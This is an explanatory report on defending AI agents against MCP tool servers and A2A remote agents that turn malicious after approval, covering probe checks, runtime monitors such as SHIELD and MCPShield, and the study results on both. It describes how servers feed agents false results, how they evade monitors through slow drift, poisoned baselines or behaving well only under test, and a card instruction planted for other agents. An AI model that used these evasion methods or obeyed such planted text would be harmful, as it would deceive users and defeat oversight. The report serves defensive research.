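`d = 1 − (1 − d_output) × (1 − d_status) × (1 − d_state)`

If the status and stored data match, `d` equals the output distance, so agreement on those two doesn't dilute a wrong output.

The first threshold, `τ_hi`, is the largest average distance that still counts as a match. The second, `γ_min`, is the smallest lead the nearest candidate must have over the next. With ProbeID's default values of 0.5 and 0.05, the result would be:

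| Nearest candidate | Second candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.30 | Accept the nearest |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | Abstain, because the two are too similar |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | Abstain, because neither matches the record |

If there is only one candidate, only the first threshold applies. After an abstention, the host can block the tool or ask the user.

### How many probes a check needs

Chen and colleagues prove that the nearest candidate is the right one with probability at least `1 − δ` if:

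`m > (2/γ²) × ln(2(n + k)/δ)`

The symbols mean:

- `m` is the number of probes sent to each candidate.
- `γ`, the margin, is how much farther from the record the closest wrong candidate is than the right one, on average over all possible probes.
- `n` is the number of original tools, and `k` is the number of impostors added to them, so `n + k` is the total number of candidates.
- `δ` is the accepted chance of picking a wrong tool.
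- `ln` is the natural logarithm.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. The average of `m` independent values between 0 and 1 is off from its expected value by `ε` or more with probability at most `2e^(−2mε²)`. With `n + k` candidates, the probability that at least one average is off by that much is at most `n + k` times this bound. If every error is below `γ/2`, the right candidate is still the nearest. Setting `ε = γ/2` and requiring the total probability of error to be below `δ` gives the formula.

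For nine candidates and `δ = 0.05`, the logarithm is `ln(360) = 5.886`. The formula then gives these numbers of probes per candidate:

| Margin `γ` | 9 candidates | 18 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48 | 53 |
| 0.2 | 295 | 329 |
| 0.05 | 4,709 | 5,264 |

The number of probes needed per candidate hardly rises as impostors are added, but it rises steeply as they become more similar to the original. The client also has to probe every candidate, so 295 probes for each of nine candidates means 2,655 calls.

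The formula covers a client that always picks the nearest candidate. A client that may abstain needs about four times as many probes to be sure of naming the right tool, or 1,178 at a margin of 0.2. For this client, `δ` limits the chance that it picks a tool and is wrong, not the error rate among its picks. If it picked a tool in only a tenth of cases, up to half of those picks could be wrong.

This assumes that the right tool is among the candidates, that the probes are independent, and that they can reveal how an impostor differs from the right tool. If an impostor gives the recorded answer to every possible probe, the margin is zero and no number of probes can detect it.

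### Changes that affect few inputs

Suppose Harrow's server starts misprinting the bank account on one invoice in twenty. The chance that 32 random probes include at least one affected invoice is:

`1 − 0.95^32 = 0.81`

A client that wanted a 95% chance would need 59 probes.

Under ProbeID's original rule, one wrong answer is not enough to reject a server. When there is only one candidate, the client accepts it if its average distance is at most the tool's own variation plus `√(ln(2/δ)/(2m))`, an allowance for sampling error that equals 0.24 for 32 probes. Even with exact comparison and a tool that normally never varies, the client would need 8 wrong answers out of 32 to reject the server, while a change affecting one input in twenty would produce an average of 1.6. With 512 probes, the client would need 31 wrong answers and could expect about 26. In a test on 22 locally run tools, ProbeID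 used all 512 probes and still accepted 14 tools after such a change.

After seeing these results, Chen and colleagues added stricter rules. For a tool whose answers never vary, the stricter version of exact comparison rejects a server after a single mismatch, so the 81% becomes the chance of rejecting the changed server. The stricter rule also makes false alarms more likely if an unchanged tool's answers vary in a way that the approval tests didn't show.

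The probes must be drawn at random because an operator who knew them could answer them correctly and cheat on everything else. The researchers tested this with a tool that adds two numbers and a copy that gave the right answer on 90% of inputs. With 16 secret probes, ProbeID identified the original in 84% of trials and abstained in the rest. With a fixed set of probes that the copy always answered correctly, ProbeID abstained every time. If the copy had replaced the original as the only candidate, it would have passed the fixed probes.

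### Finding the right tool among identical descriptions

Chen and colleagues tested tool identification on recorded answers from real web services. In each of 450 cases, they hid the original tool among eight copies that had the same description but returned altered values or dropped a field. ProbeID picked the original in 95.6% of cases, using at most 12 probes. Methods that read the descriptions did no better than chance (11%).

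In another test with four copies per tool, the researchers compared ProbeID with simpler methods. They also repeated the test after adding ten fields with constantly changing values, under names that ProbeID doesn't remove:

| Method | Original answers | With changing fields |
|---|---|---|
| ProbeID's distance | 95.2% | 95.0% |
| Exact comparison | 95.2% | 8.3% |
| Only the type and length of each answer | 92.7% | 85.1% |
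| Hash of the tool definition | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Random choice | 19.0% | 19.0% |

The third row suggests that most of the altered copies were easy to spot, so we can't infer much from the 95% about a careful attacker. Exact comparison did just as well on the original answers and is easier to build. It failed once honest answers contained changing fields, but the office could fix this by adding the names of those fields to the list.

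That list has to be chosen carefully, because the client can't detect a change in a field that it removes. For example, ProbeID removes any field called `date`, so it would miss a server that put the wrong date on every invoice.

In these tests ProbeID always had to choose a candidate. When the researchers applied thresholds based on their proof to the 450 cases with eight copies, ProbeID made no wrong choices but chose a candidate in only 69 cases. Twelve probes are too few for the proof's guarantee to be of much practical use.

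### Wrong values in an agent's work

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the check protects an agent while it carries out tasks. They gave an agent 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, a benchmark that uses live MCP servers, and replaced four servers for calculations and unit conversions with altered versions under the same names. Afterwards they replayed the agent's calls on the original servers to see which answers had been wrong. They counted a task as tainted if the agent received at least one wrong value.

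| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among the calls they could check | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Calls blocked | 0 | 102 |
| Tainted tasks | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Task success | 100% | 100% |

The language model that graded the work gave slightly higher average scores to the runs with altered servers, so the task success scores did not reflect the harm. The grader was the same model as the agent, which makes it a weak judge, but a user who saw only the finished tasks could easily have missed the wrong values too.

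All 20 remaining wrong answers came from two tools. One computes a property of a stored matrix, and the probes named matrices that didn't exist, so the original and altered versions returned the same error. The other converts several units at once, and ProbeID could generate only seven different probes for it, none of which used a changed conversion. More probes of the same kind would not have helped. Someone who knew the tools could have written a probe that first created a matrix, so it is worth adding a few probes by hand.

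ProbeID blocked no calls when the servers were genuine, but it used up to 512 probes per check and about 126,000 in total in the run with altered servers. Exact comparison with at most 32 probes per check did about as well, with 8 tainted tasks, and used 8,412 probes in total. That is still about seven probes for every call the agent made for its own work, and recording the reference answers took another 76,174 calls.

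The result on real drift is weaker. Seven tools changed during the eleven-week census, and exact comparison with up to 32 probes would have rejected three of them. Of the four it would have accepted, three had only one recorded probe.

### Changes that test calls miss

Like a pin, ProbeID depends on the tool being trustworthy when it is first recorded. If the tool gave a false account number at approval, the same number would pass every later check. A contract can avoid this if the office takes the expected account number from its own bank records instead of from the tool.

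This kind of test also doesn't detect side effects that are missing from the tool's answer, such as the hidden copies of emails that `postmark-mcp` sent. A test mailbox would not have shown those copies either, so a tester would have had to read Postmark's own log of sent mail.

Tests can also miss changes that affect only untested inputs. Chen and colleagues built a tool that should return a secret only to callers with a valid token, and an altered version that accepted any token. Probes with invalid tokens exposed the altered version immediately. The researchers note that a version that accepted a password known only to the attacker would have passed, because no probe would have contained that password.

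Small changes in large answers are also hard to detect. In a test where a server returned 40 records in one answer, one altered field produced a distance of only 0.002. If Harrow had a tool that listed invoices, one false account number in a long list could change the average too little to be noticed. A contract clause that checks each account number separately would not have this problem.

A server may also recognize the probes. Test calls generated from a schema can look odd, and hundreds of them in a row don't resemble an architecture office's usual billing calls. The proof doesn't cover a server that learns the probes over time and adapts. The office should at least send the probes from its normal client and account, because a server can treat each client differently, as Deadbugz did.

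The comparison can become useless for tools whose answers vary a lot. One weather tool's answers differed from each other by up to 0.91 on the scale of 0 to 1. Adding ProbeID's allowance for sampling error raised the threshold above 1, so ProbeID would have accepted any replacement.

ProbeID can also reject harmless updates. Chen and colleagues made harmless changes to the answers of real tools. ProbeID rejected all 16 tools whose error messages they had reworded, and 5 of 7 local tools to which they had added a field. It did not reject tools when only the format had changed. After each rejection, someone has to decide whether to record new reference answers. If they do so after a malicious update, later tests will treat the harmful behaviour as correct.

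### Tools that write or spend

Most of these experiments used tools that only read data or calculate. A probe of `send_invoice` would create a real invoice and send a real email, so running 512 of them would be seriously disruptive. The usual solution is a sandbox, a separate copy of the service where calls have no outside effect.

A sandbox also prevents earlier probes from affecting a test by changing the tool's stored data. Chen and colleagues tested a counter that adds one at every call and a copy that adds two. On a shared server, earlier probes had already moved the counter, so even the original no longer matched its record, and ProbeID abstained in all 30 trials. When each test started on a fresh server, ProbeID identified the original every time. In a similar test with a tool that stores values, it detected an altered version that silently ignored updates to existing entries.

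The office can make a sandbox for a local package that does all its work on the office's computer. Only Harrow can provide one for its remote service, and a dishonest operator could make the service behave correctly in the sandbox while cheating on real invoices. A test there would still catch many honest mistakes, but it would be weak evidence of how the service handles real customers' invoices.

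To test the live service, the office could bill a customer whose mailbox it controls, at irregular times and for ordinary amounts, then cancel the invoices. It would have to keep these test invoices out of its accounts and tax returns, so it could probably manage only a few a month. Checking the account number on three of them would catch a change that affects every invoice, but would have about an 86% chance of missing a change that affects one in twenty (`0.95^3`).

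## Watching a tool's responses while the agent uses it

The office can make only a few test calls to `send_invoice` each month, but its assistant makes real calls all the time. A runtime monitor is a program that checks those real calls and can hold back a suspicious response before the model reads it. It needs no test invoices, so the server can't evade it by behaving well only during tests. However, holding back a response doesn't undo the call. If Harrow has already emailed a false invoice, the monitor can only warn the office afterwards.

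### What a monitor sees

A monitor running in the client or in a gateway sees each call's tool name, arguments, response and duration. It has to keep its own record of these because MCP does not require anyone to log tool calls (*ChainWatch*, 2026). If the server runs in a sandbox on the office's computer, the monitor can also record which files the server opens and which addresses it contacts. The monitor can't see what a remote server does with the data it receives.

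Scanners work on different material. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, describes MCP-Scan as a tool that reads client configurations and tool definitions before anything runs. MCP Defender, by contrast, watches live traffic in Cursor, VS Code and other hosts. The two approaches cover different changes:

| Change after approval | Definition scanner | Response monitor | Monitor of a local server's files and connections |
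|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a description | Can find them | Misses them | Misses them |
| False values in a response | Misses them | Finds some | Misses them |
| A local package connects to an attacker | Misses it | Misses it | Can find it |
| `postmark-mcp` adds a hidden recipient | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it only by reading the request to Postmark |
| A remote operator sells the data | Misses it | Misses it | Does not apply |

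Many live monitors look for forbidden actions. A false bank account in a well-formed response breaks no general rule, so a monitor needs a baseline, a record of normal responses, to notice it. Suppose Harrow's responses include the bank account printed on the invoice and a small processing fee. After some honest calls, the monitor could hold this:

| Field | Earlier responses | Response it would flag |
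|---|---|---|
| Bank account | Always the same | A different account |
| Payment terms | Always present | Missing |
| Fee | Middle half between €1.80 and €2.20 | €6.00 |

For the fee, the monitor needs a limit. A common method uses the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values, which is €0.40 here. If the monitor allows three times that width above the upper quartile, the limit is:

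`2.20 + 3 × 0.40 = €3.40`

The monitor can then log an unusual response, ask the user about it, or block it and send the agent an error instead.

### How TrustShiftProbe tested servers that turn

*TrustShiftProbe*, published in August 2026, tested the attack and a monitor of this kind. Its 360 tasks cover nine attacks in four domains (financial analysis, navigation, browser automation and code repositories). GPT-4o wrote the tasks so that each needed several tool calls, and each session allowed at most 15. The server passed on true results at first, then began altering them at a set or randomly chosen call, without changing its tool definitions.

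The researchers ran six models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic, Grok 4.3 from xAI, and Qwen3.5 Flash from Alibaba. Newer models have since come out, and the three OpenAI models date from 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for an agent in use today.

The attack success rate covers only exposed sessions, in which the agent called the tool after the switch and received the altered result. An attack succeeded if the agent adopted the server's version in its final answer, and failed if the agent answered correctly or reported the manipulation. Overall, attacks succeeded in 69.5% of exposed sessions, ranging from 60.2% for GPT-5 to 74.1% for GPT-4.1.

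The kind of attack mattered much more than the model. The last column of this table is for SHIELD, the study's own monitor. Single figures are averages, and ranges run from the lowest to the highest model:

| What the server did after the switch | Success without a monitor | Success with SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| Returned nothing, or timed out | 94–100% | 94–100% |
| Returned true data about the wrong entity | 90.6% | 74.0% |
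| Left out notes on how to handle the data | 90.8% | 43.1% |
| Imitated a partly failed authorization and left out restrictions | 94.3% | 40.0% |
| Reversed values, such as "pass" to "fail" | 87.9% | 38.3% |
| Shifted values a little at each call | 77.1% | 40.5% |
| Cut results short, as if another service had failed | 28–90% | 23–58% |
| Tried to obtain local secrets in one step | 5–11% | 3–11% |
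| Tried to collect secrets in pieces | 0–55% | 0–39% |

Attempts to supply wrong or incomplete data usually succeeded, while attempts to widen the server's access mostly failed. The researchers attribute this to developers training models to resist instructions hidden in tool results, but not to doubt the facts in them. The main exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which revealed secrets piece by piece in 54.8% of sessions.

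In two of the most successful attacks, the agent still leaked private data from a result after the server removed the notes marking that data as restricted. An operator who wants an agent to reveal something may therefore have more success deleting a warning than adding an instruction.

All the tasks mainly involved looking things up. None had an agent submit a payment or make any other change that is hard to reverse, so the study doesn't show how often an agent would act on a false result from a tool like `send_invoice`.

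### Whether the honest phase lowers the agent's guard

*TrustShiftProbe* calls its 69.5% result "direct evidence" that the honest phase makes the agent less wary. That conclusion needs a comparison with a server that lies from the first call, which the paper doesn't report. It does list varying when the server starts lying as a next experiment.

Agents accept false answers even from tools that haven't first given them correct ones. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with tools whose relevant content was false from the start. When web search returned a plausible wrong value, the models adopted it in 68.0% of cases. The average was 40.1% for summaries from another AI agent and 35.5% for calculations. On a smaller set of search questions, four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, adopted about half of the false values.

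Even on search questions that the models had answered correctly without a tool, they switched to the false answer 56.4% of the time. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several named Albert II after a false search result.

The 68.0% and 69.5% figures come from different tasks, so their similarity isn't evidence about the effect of timing. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) did vary the timing and found that earlier attacks worked better, but it altered tool descriptions rather than results. The honest phase may still make agents somewhat more trusting, but its more certain benefit to an attacker is that the server passes a review that makes fewer than N calls.

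### SHIELD's three tiers

SHIELD sits between the agent and the server and checks each response in up to three tiers, from cheapest to most expensive:

1. **Structure.** SHIELD looks for suspicious field names from a fixed list, an empty result where earlier ones had content, a field that has become blank, and a response that leaves out the requested entity or fails on one that worked before. This takes less than 0.1 milliseconds.
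2. **Statistics.** It compares numbers with the interquartile range of earlier responses, and checks for new or missing fields, an unusual number of records and irregular timing.
3. **Plausibility.** A language model reads the response beside an earlier honest one, the user's goal and the name of the requested entity. It answers "clean", "suspicious" or "compromised".

Each tier can raise a flag of low, medium or high severity. If a flag reaches the severity the operator has chosen, SHIELD blocks the response and sends the agent an error.

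With SHIELD, the attacks' success rate fell from 69.5% to 42.7%, so the monitor prevented nearly two in five of the attacks that would have worked. These figures use only the first two tiers, at the medium setting, so they don't measure how much the third tier adds. The third tier is meant to catch false values that the first two miss because they look normal.

The benefit varied by domain. Attack success fell from 70.6% to 26.8% in browser automation and from 73.8% to 28.9% in financial analysis, but only from 70.0% to 64.7% for code repositories. Repository tools return large responses with many fields, which makes the baseline noisier and small alterations harder to detect.

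One of SHIELD's weaknesses is withheld data. It can detect that a server has stopped returning results, but it can't supply them, so the study still counts the attack as successful. The remaining 42.7% therefore includes attacks that SHIELD may well have detected. A quick, clear stop is better for the user than an agent that keeps trying, even if the task fails either way.

True data about the wrong entity, such as Porto's weather in reply to a question about Lisbon, is more dangerous because it looks normal. SHIELD reduced this attack's success rate only from 90.6% to 74.0%.

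The results may also make SHIELD look somewhat better than it is, because the same team designed the attacks and the defence, and the first tier's list of suspicious field names draws on the team's catalogue of attacks. The researchers calibrated the statistical limits on separate tasks, which helps, but they did not test an attacker who knows how SHIELD works and adapts to it.

### What a 7.7% false alarm rate means

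SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest responses. The researchers call this low, but Harrow's customer with 40 calls a day would get about three false alarms daily. A task that needs ten honest calls would have about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent (`1 − 0.923^10`).

Most alarms would also be false, because most responses are harmless. Suppose 10 of 10,000 responses are harmful and the monitor catches all 10. It would also flag about 769 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 78 would be real. People reviewing these alarms would probably soon start dismissing them, as they do with permission prompts.

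A company could reduce the number by blocking only on high-severity flags, or by monitoring only the fields that matter. For `send_invoice`, a changed bank account should trigger an alarm every time, since it should almost never change by accident. An unusual fee could go into a weekly report.

### Early, late and slow attacks

A monitor of this kind needs a baseline of honest responses. *TrustShiftProbe* describes how a server that waits until after review to change its responses is more likely to pass, but also gives the monitor a clean baseline, which makes the change easier to detect. If a server returns false responses from the first call, they become part of the baseline and are harder to detect.

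This also affects servers that become harmful later, because SHIELD learns a new baseline in each session. If Harrow began printing a false account number on Monday evening, SHIELD would record that number as normal in Tuesday's session. Attacks such as `postmark-mcp` lasted for days, so an office would need to keep its baseline between sessions and link it to the server's verified identity. The office could also start with reference answers from test calls.

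A slow attack is harder to detect. With the fee limit of €3.40, Harrow could raise its usual €2.00 fee to €3.30 at once, a 65% increase, without triggering an alarm. If it raised the fee by 1% a week instead, it would take 54 weeks to cross the limit. A monitor that updates its baseline from recent responses might never raise an alarm, because its limit would rise along with the fee.

*TrustShiftProbe* tested gradual changes, and SHIELD cut their success rate from 77.1% to 40.5%. But each change had to fit into a session of at most 15 calls, so the result is weak evidence of how well SHIELD would work against an operator who takes months. The researchers leave that experiment to future work.

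Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1950s under the name of change-point detection, which *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes for AI systems in use. One classic method adds up small deviations instead of judging each value alone. For Harrow's fee, the running sum could be:

`S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + fee_t − 2.10)`

The sum starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when it exceeds 2. The figure of 2.10 is the normal fee plus an allowance of €0.10. Leaving random variation aside, the results would be:

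| New fee | Added to the sum per invoice | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| €3.30 | €1.20 | At the 2nd invoice |
| €2.30 | €0.20 | At the 11th invoice |
| €2.10 | Nothing | Never |

An operator who knows the rule can still overcharge by up to €0.10 per invoice indefinitely. The method doesn't catch every slow attack, but it limits how much a steady one can take per invoice. A smaller allowance or a lower alarm level would detect changes sooner but cause more false alarms.

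The running sum also needs a fixed reference, but honest services change, so the reference sometimes has to be updated. Harrow may raise its fee openly, and Chen and colleagues found that some tools' answers drift from their first recorded values without any attack. If software accepts each new reference automatically, an attacker can move the reference to any value in small steps. If a person reviews each update, the record should show the original value beside the proposed one, so that the reviewer can see how much a year of small increases adds up to.

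### MCPShield's record of files and connections

*MCPShield*, from February 2026, follows its test calls with two more stages. While a tool runs, it confines the server to a sandbox and records which files the server touches and which addresses it contacts. After five calls it has a baseline, and after every third call a language model compares recent behaviour with that baseline and gives a score from 1 to 5. By default, MCPShield rejects the server at a score of 4.

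The researchers tested this on 16 versions of a rug pull, in which a server switched to harmful tools at a random point between the 5th and 15th calls. Without the defence, all the attacks succeeded. With it, six models stopped between 79% and 97.5% of them on average. The stages contributed very unequally:

| Stage | Share of attacks stopped, depending on the model |
|---|---|
| Test calls before use | 2–55% |
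| Files and connections during a call | 35–58% |
| Comparison with the baseline | 1–27% |

The first row is surprising because a server that has not yet turned malicious should pass its test calls. Some of the test calls may have counted towards the switch, or the model may have rejected servers for other reasons. Either way, the share in that row is weak evidence about an attacker who waits longer.

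For most models, the record of files and connections helped the most. This is encouraging for local packages, because such a record could expose a connection like the one in `mcp-runcommand-server` even when the tool's output looks normal. But the researchers tested servers that run on the user's side, and say that remote ones, such as Harrow's, still need other protection.

The false alarm rates differ widely too. Depending on the model, *MCPShield* wrongly rejected between 2.4% and 29.4% of honest servers. SHIELD's 7.7% is a rate for individual responses, so it can't be compared with MCPShield's range. The detection rates can't be compared either, because the two studies used different attacks, and an attack in the SHIELD study counts as failed only if the agent avoids the false answer.

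Both tests gave the monitor nearly ideal conditions. The server was honest until the monitor had finished learning, and changed soon afterwards. Neither test shows how a monitor would perform over months of ordinary updates, when real attacks are rare.

### What to do after an alarm

Blocking one response may not be enough, since the next may also be false. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends reducing what the agent may do as soon as something looks wrong. The host would pause tools that change anything, require a person's approval, revoke short-lived credentials and limit outgoing traffic, but keep the session's records for an investigation. For the office, this could mean the assistant continues to draft invoices but nobody sends them through Harrow.

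A monitor should also avoid passing on only the part of a response that looks sound. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested four agents in 2,100 runs with faulty tools. When a fault left agents with partial data, up to 38% of runs ended in a confident false answer, whereas agents more often admitted failure when the tool simply refused. A monitor that checked the agents' work against the tools' output and told them what to correct reduced such false answers from 17.3% to 10.8%, though it could not have helped if the output itself was false.

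*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents can do worse with persistently misleading tool feedback than with no feedback, so keeping a doubtful tool in use can be worse than having none.

A host that keeps a trust score for each server has to prevent a long record of good responses from hiding a violation. A simple score is `α / (α + β)`, where `α` counts good responses and `β` bad ones, each starting at 1. After 100 good responses and one bad one, the score is still 101/103, or 98%. *DynaTrust* (2026), a defence for groups of agents, gives confirmed violations much more weight, so trust falls much faster than it rises. If one violation counted as much as 100 good responses, the score would drop to 50%. The extra weight helps only after something has detected the violation.

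### Second sources for important facts

Telling an assistant like the office's to be more sceptical has little effect. When Yang and colleagues instructed six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, the models still adopted 70.0% of false search results, down from 75.4%, and 30.4% of false calculation results, down from 40.2%. Some models noticed the conflict and kept the false answer anyway. Across search and calculations, the models warned the user in only 4.2% of the final answers that contained false content.

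A second check helps if it brings in new evidence. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, gave a model 24 data questions with corrupted tool results, then a second attempt at each, twice. They compared starting again with reviewing the first attempt:

| Evidence in the second attempt | Correct after starting again | Correct after a review |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 48 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
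| Still corrupted | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

A model that reviews its work using the same false data it worked from will usually confirm the error. Checking whether a value looks reasonable isn't enough either. In one example, a tool gives the correct highest revenue, $450,000, but attaches it to the wrong store, and only the original table shows which store earned it.

*FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in questions about company filings. The researchers changed one figure in the evidence that a model read, then checked its answers. Checking against the altered evidence caught 35% of the resulting errors, while checking against the original filing passage caught 77%. For a stronger reasoning model, the rates were 68% and 90%. Asking the first model the same question repeatedly and measuring how often its answers agreed gave no warning, because agreement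 rose slightly while accuracy fell from 50% to zero. The researchers treat these results as an upper limit because the correct passage was always available.

Their system also made the kind of mistake that SHIELD handles worst. In a live test, it answered questions about NVIDIA and Alphabet with sample data for AMD. Both answers passed the built-in check, which compared the numbers with the system's notes but didn't check whether they were for the right company.

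Detecting missing data also requires a source outside the tool. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes an archive search that matched 4,772 documents but returned only 20, under the heading "Found 20 document(s)". Neither the agent nor a program checking the agent's answer could tell that the rest existed. A count taken directly from the database would reveal the gap, but a baseline of the tool's past responses wouldn't, because the tool had always worked this way.

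For the office, the most useful second sources are ones that Harrow doesn't control:

| Fact | Second source |
|---|---|
| Bank account on the invoice | The office's own bank records |
| Amount | The contract or timesheet |
| Customer's email address | The office's contact list |
| Whether the customer received the invoice | The customer |

Ordinary software can run the first three checks on a draft, without a language model. To check facts outside its own records, such as an exchange rate, the office would need another provider. But if both tools bought their data from the same supplier, they would repeat the same error.

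In a separate test by Tao and Yin, running an agent twice took about 36 seconds per task instead of 17, so the office would probably reserve second checks for payments, contracts and other things that are hard to undo. If two sources disagree, the office knows only that at least one is wrong, so it should hold the invoice until someone finds out which.

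## Remote agents that change behind an A2A agent card

Suppose the office stops calling `send_invoice` and hands the whole billing job to Harrow's agent over A2A. Unlike an MCP tool, which takes fixed arguments, Harrow's agent reads a request in ordinary language, decides how to carry it out, and may pass parts of the job to other agents. Harrow can replace the agent's model or rewrite its instructions without changing the agent card.

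A2A is designed to let an agent's internals change without disrupting its partners, and *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the protocol's benefits. It is also the main problem for an office that relies on an old approval, because the agent may have changed since then.

### One billing job before and after a change

In March, the office's orchestrator sends Harrow's agent the request "Bill the Marlow project for March", with a timesheet of ten entries, each for 3.5 hours at €90 an hour. By June, Harrow has switched to a cheaper model and told it to bill every started hour in full. Harrow has also hired Pell Collections, another fictional company, whose agent chases late payers. The June timesheet has the same hours.

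| Step | March | June | What the orchestrator receives in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the card | Version 1.2.0 | Version 1.2.0 | The same card as in March |
| Work out the amount | 35 hours, €3,150 | 40 hours, €3,600 | Nothing until the invoice is ready |
| Send the invoice | Harrow's agent | Harrow's agent | The status "completed" and a copy of the invoice |
| Chase a late payment | Harrow's agent | Pell's agent, with the customer's details | The status "working" |

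The agent's card and address still match what the office approved, but its code and behaviour have changed, and a company the office never approved now handles the office's customer data. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *A2ABreak* that a client can't verify what a remote agent does with a task or with the credentials it collects.

The office can still find the extra €450 by multiplying its own hours by its own rate, but it has no comparable way to discover Pell. Harrow may not have meant any harm, since it could have announced both changes in its terms of business and seen no reason to edit a card that lists only "issue and chase invoices".

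### Answers that vary from one job to the next

A language model can answer the same request differently on two occasions, so one wrong answer is weaker evidence of a change than it would be for an ordinary tool. Suppose Harrow's agent gets 5% of invoices wrong in March and 15% in June. The office sends 50 independent test jobs and treats six or more errors as a sign of change:

| Agent | Chance of an alarm |
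|---|---|
| Unchanged, 5% errors | About 4% |
| Changed, 15% errors | About 78% |

Even 50 test jobs, far more than the office could run in a month, would miss the change about one time in five.

Another customer can also make the remote agent's answers drift, even if Harrow changes nothing. A2A groups related tasks under a context identifier, and the agent can draw on earlier messages in that context. Lotfi and colleagues found that the specification does not assign contexts an owner. Any Harrow customer who can log in and knows the office's context identifier could add a task to that context, receive answers that draw on the office's messages, and leave text that distorts later jobs.

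Lotfi and colleagues found this flaw by having language models turn version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions, then search it for attacks that break no rule. Automated checks accepted 16 candidates, and the researchers kept 11 after reviewing them. The researchers assumed that everyone follows every recommendation and turns on every optional safeguard, so these are gaps in the rules rather than programming mistakes. The method doesn't show how many products have the flaws or whether anyone has exploited them. The researchers reported the two most serious flaws, including this one, to A2A's maintainers and are working with them on changes.

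### Agents that the office never approved

The other flaw they reported concerns delegation. In A2A, each agent proves its identity only to the next agent in the chain. Suppose Pell's agent wants to read the office's mailbox to see whether a customer has replied:

1. Pell's agent gives its task the status "authorization required".
2. Harrow's agent passes the request on by giving its own task the same status.
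3. The office's orchestrator shows the request to an employee.
4. The employee logs in at the email provider and grants access.

The rules normally require a message that explains what access the agent needs, but no field identifies the agent that started the request. The employee may think the request came from Harrow, or even from the office's own orchestrator. The email provider doesn't learn the origin from the protocol either.

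The A2A Project recommends that credentials go directly to the agent that needs them. If the parties send them back through the chain instead, every agent along the way may see them. The specification recommends tying each credential to the agent that asked for it and encrypting sensitive ones, but requires neither. If Harrow turned harmful after approval, its agent could keep a copy of Pell's credential and use it later.

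Lotfi and colleagues propose credentials that only one holder can use and a signed token that names the original requester and every agent in the chain. In a formal model of the protocol, the attack succeeded without the token and failed with it. Until A2A adopts something similar, the office could refuse any request that doesn't name the company that will use the access. This helps mainly against carelessness, because a dishonest agent could give a false name.

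### How a card signature works

Harrow can sign its card, which ties the content to a key. A signer following the A2A specification takes these steps:

1. Remove the `signatures` field, and any default values that the rules leave out.
2. Put the remaining JSON into the standard form defined by RFC 8785, the one that mcp-warden uses for pins.
3. Sign the result with Harrow's private key, together with a short header that names the signing method and the key.
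4. Add the signature to the card.

The signature therefore covers the name, description, skills, addresses and login methods. To check it, a client rebuilds the signed text and verifies the signature with Harrow's public key. The client can take that key from its own store of trusted keys or fetch it from a web address that the signer may put in the header.

An intruder who replaces the card on Harrow's website can sign the new card with their own key and include the address of their own key file. A client that trusts that address will find a valid signature. A client can avoid this by storing Harrow's key at approval or getting it from a source that the card doesn't choose. Lotfi and colleagues list the trust model for signing keys among the 11 flaws they identify.

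Signing is optional under the specification. Clients SHOULD verify at least one signature before they trust a card, and they MUST NOT use expired or revoked keys. Both development kits that the Agentic AI Foundation describes include functions for signing and checking cards. But in AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to turn on signing and checking separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*, so the office's client could still fail to check cards that Harrow had signed correctly.

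| Event | Would a signature check fail? |
|---|---|
| Someone edits a registry's copy of the card | Yes |
| An intruder replaces the card, and the client has stored Harrow's key | Yes, unless the intruder also has Harrow's private key |
| An intruder replaces the card, and the client fetches the key from the new card's address | No |
| An intruder removes the signature, and the client accepts unsigned cards | No, because there is nothing to check |
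| Someone supplies an old card that Harrow once signed | No, while the key remains valid |
| Harrow lists a skill that its agent doesn't have | No |
| Harrow rewrites its card and signs it again | No |
| Harrow changes the model, instructions or subcontractors | No |

The old card passes because the header fields in the specification don't include a date. A client can close several of these gaps by storing the approved card as well as the key. It should then refuse an unsigned card from an agent that used to sign, and ask for new approval when a signed card changes. The case in the last row would still pass, because Harrow hasn't changed any text the client can compare.

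### Refreshing a card

Like the discovery guide, the specification's caching rules don't require a client to compare a new card with the approved one. The rules are all recommendations or options. For instance, if Harrow gives no expiry time, the client may choose one. A client whose developer copied Harrow's details into a configuration file may never fetch the card, and the A2A Project notes that someone has to update such a client by hand.

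Harrow can also publish a short public card and a longer one for customers who log in, and a registry may show different cards to different clients. The office should therefore pin every card its account receives. If it pinned only the public card, Harrow could add a skill to the longer one without triggering a comparison.

### What researchers found in 310 real cards

Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, searched 36.1 million domains for agent cards and found 310 valid ones, about one per 116,000 domains. Public A2A agents were evidently still rare. The search probably missed many other agents, because it started only from registered domains and could not reach private networks.

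Two people read every card and agreed on 300 of them. After discussing the rest, they classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency analysis agent and contained an instruction for other agents to make it their top recommendation, which is dishonest advertising but much less serious than stealing data. The labels apply only to the cards' text, so an agent with a benign card could still have been harmful. The paper doesn't report how many cards were signed, so it doesn't show how widely operators use signing, A2A's main protection.

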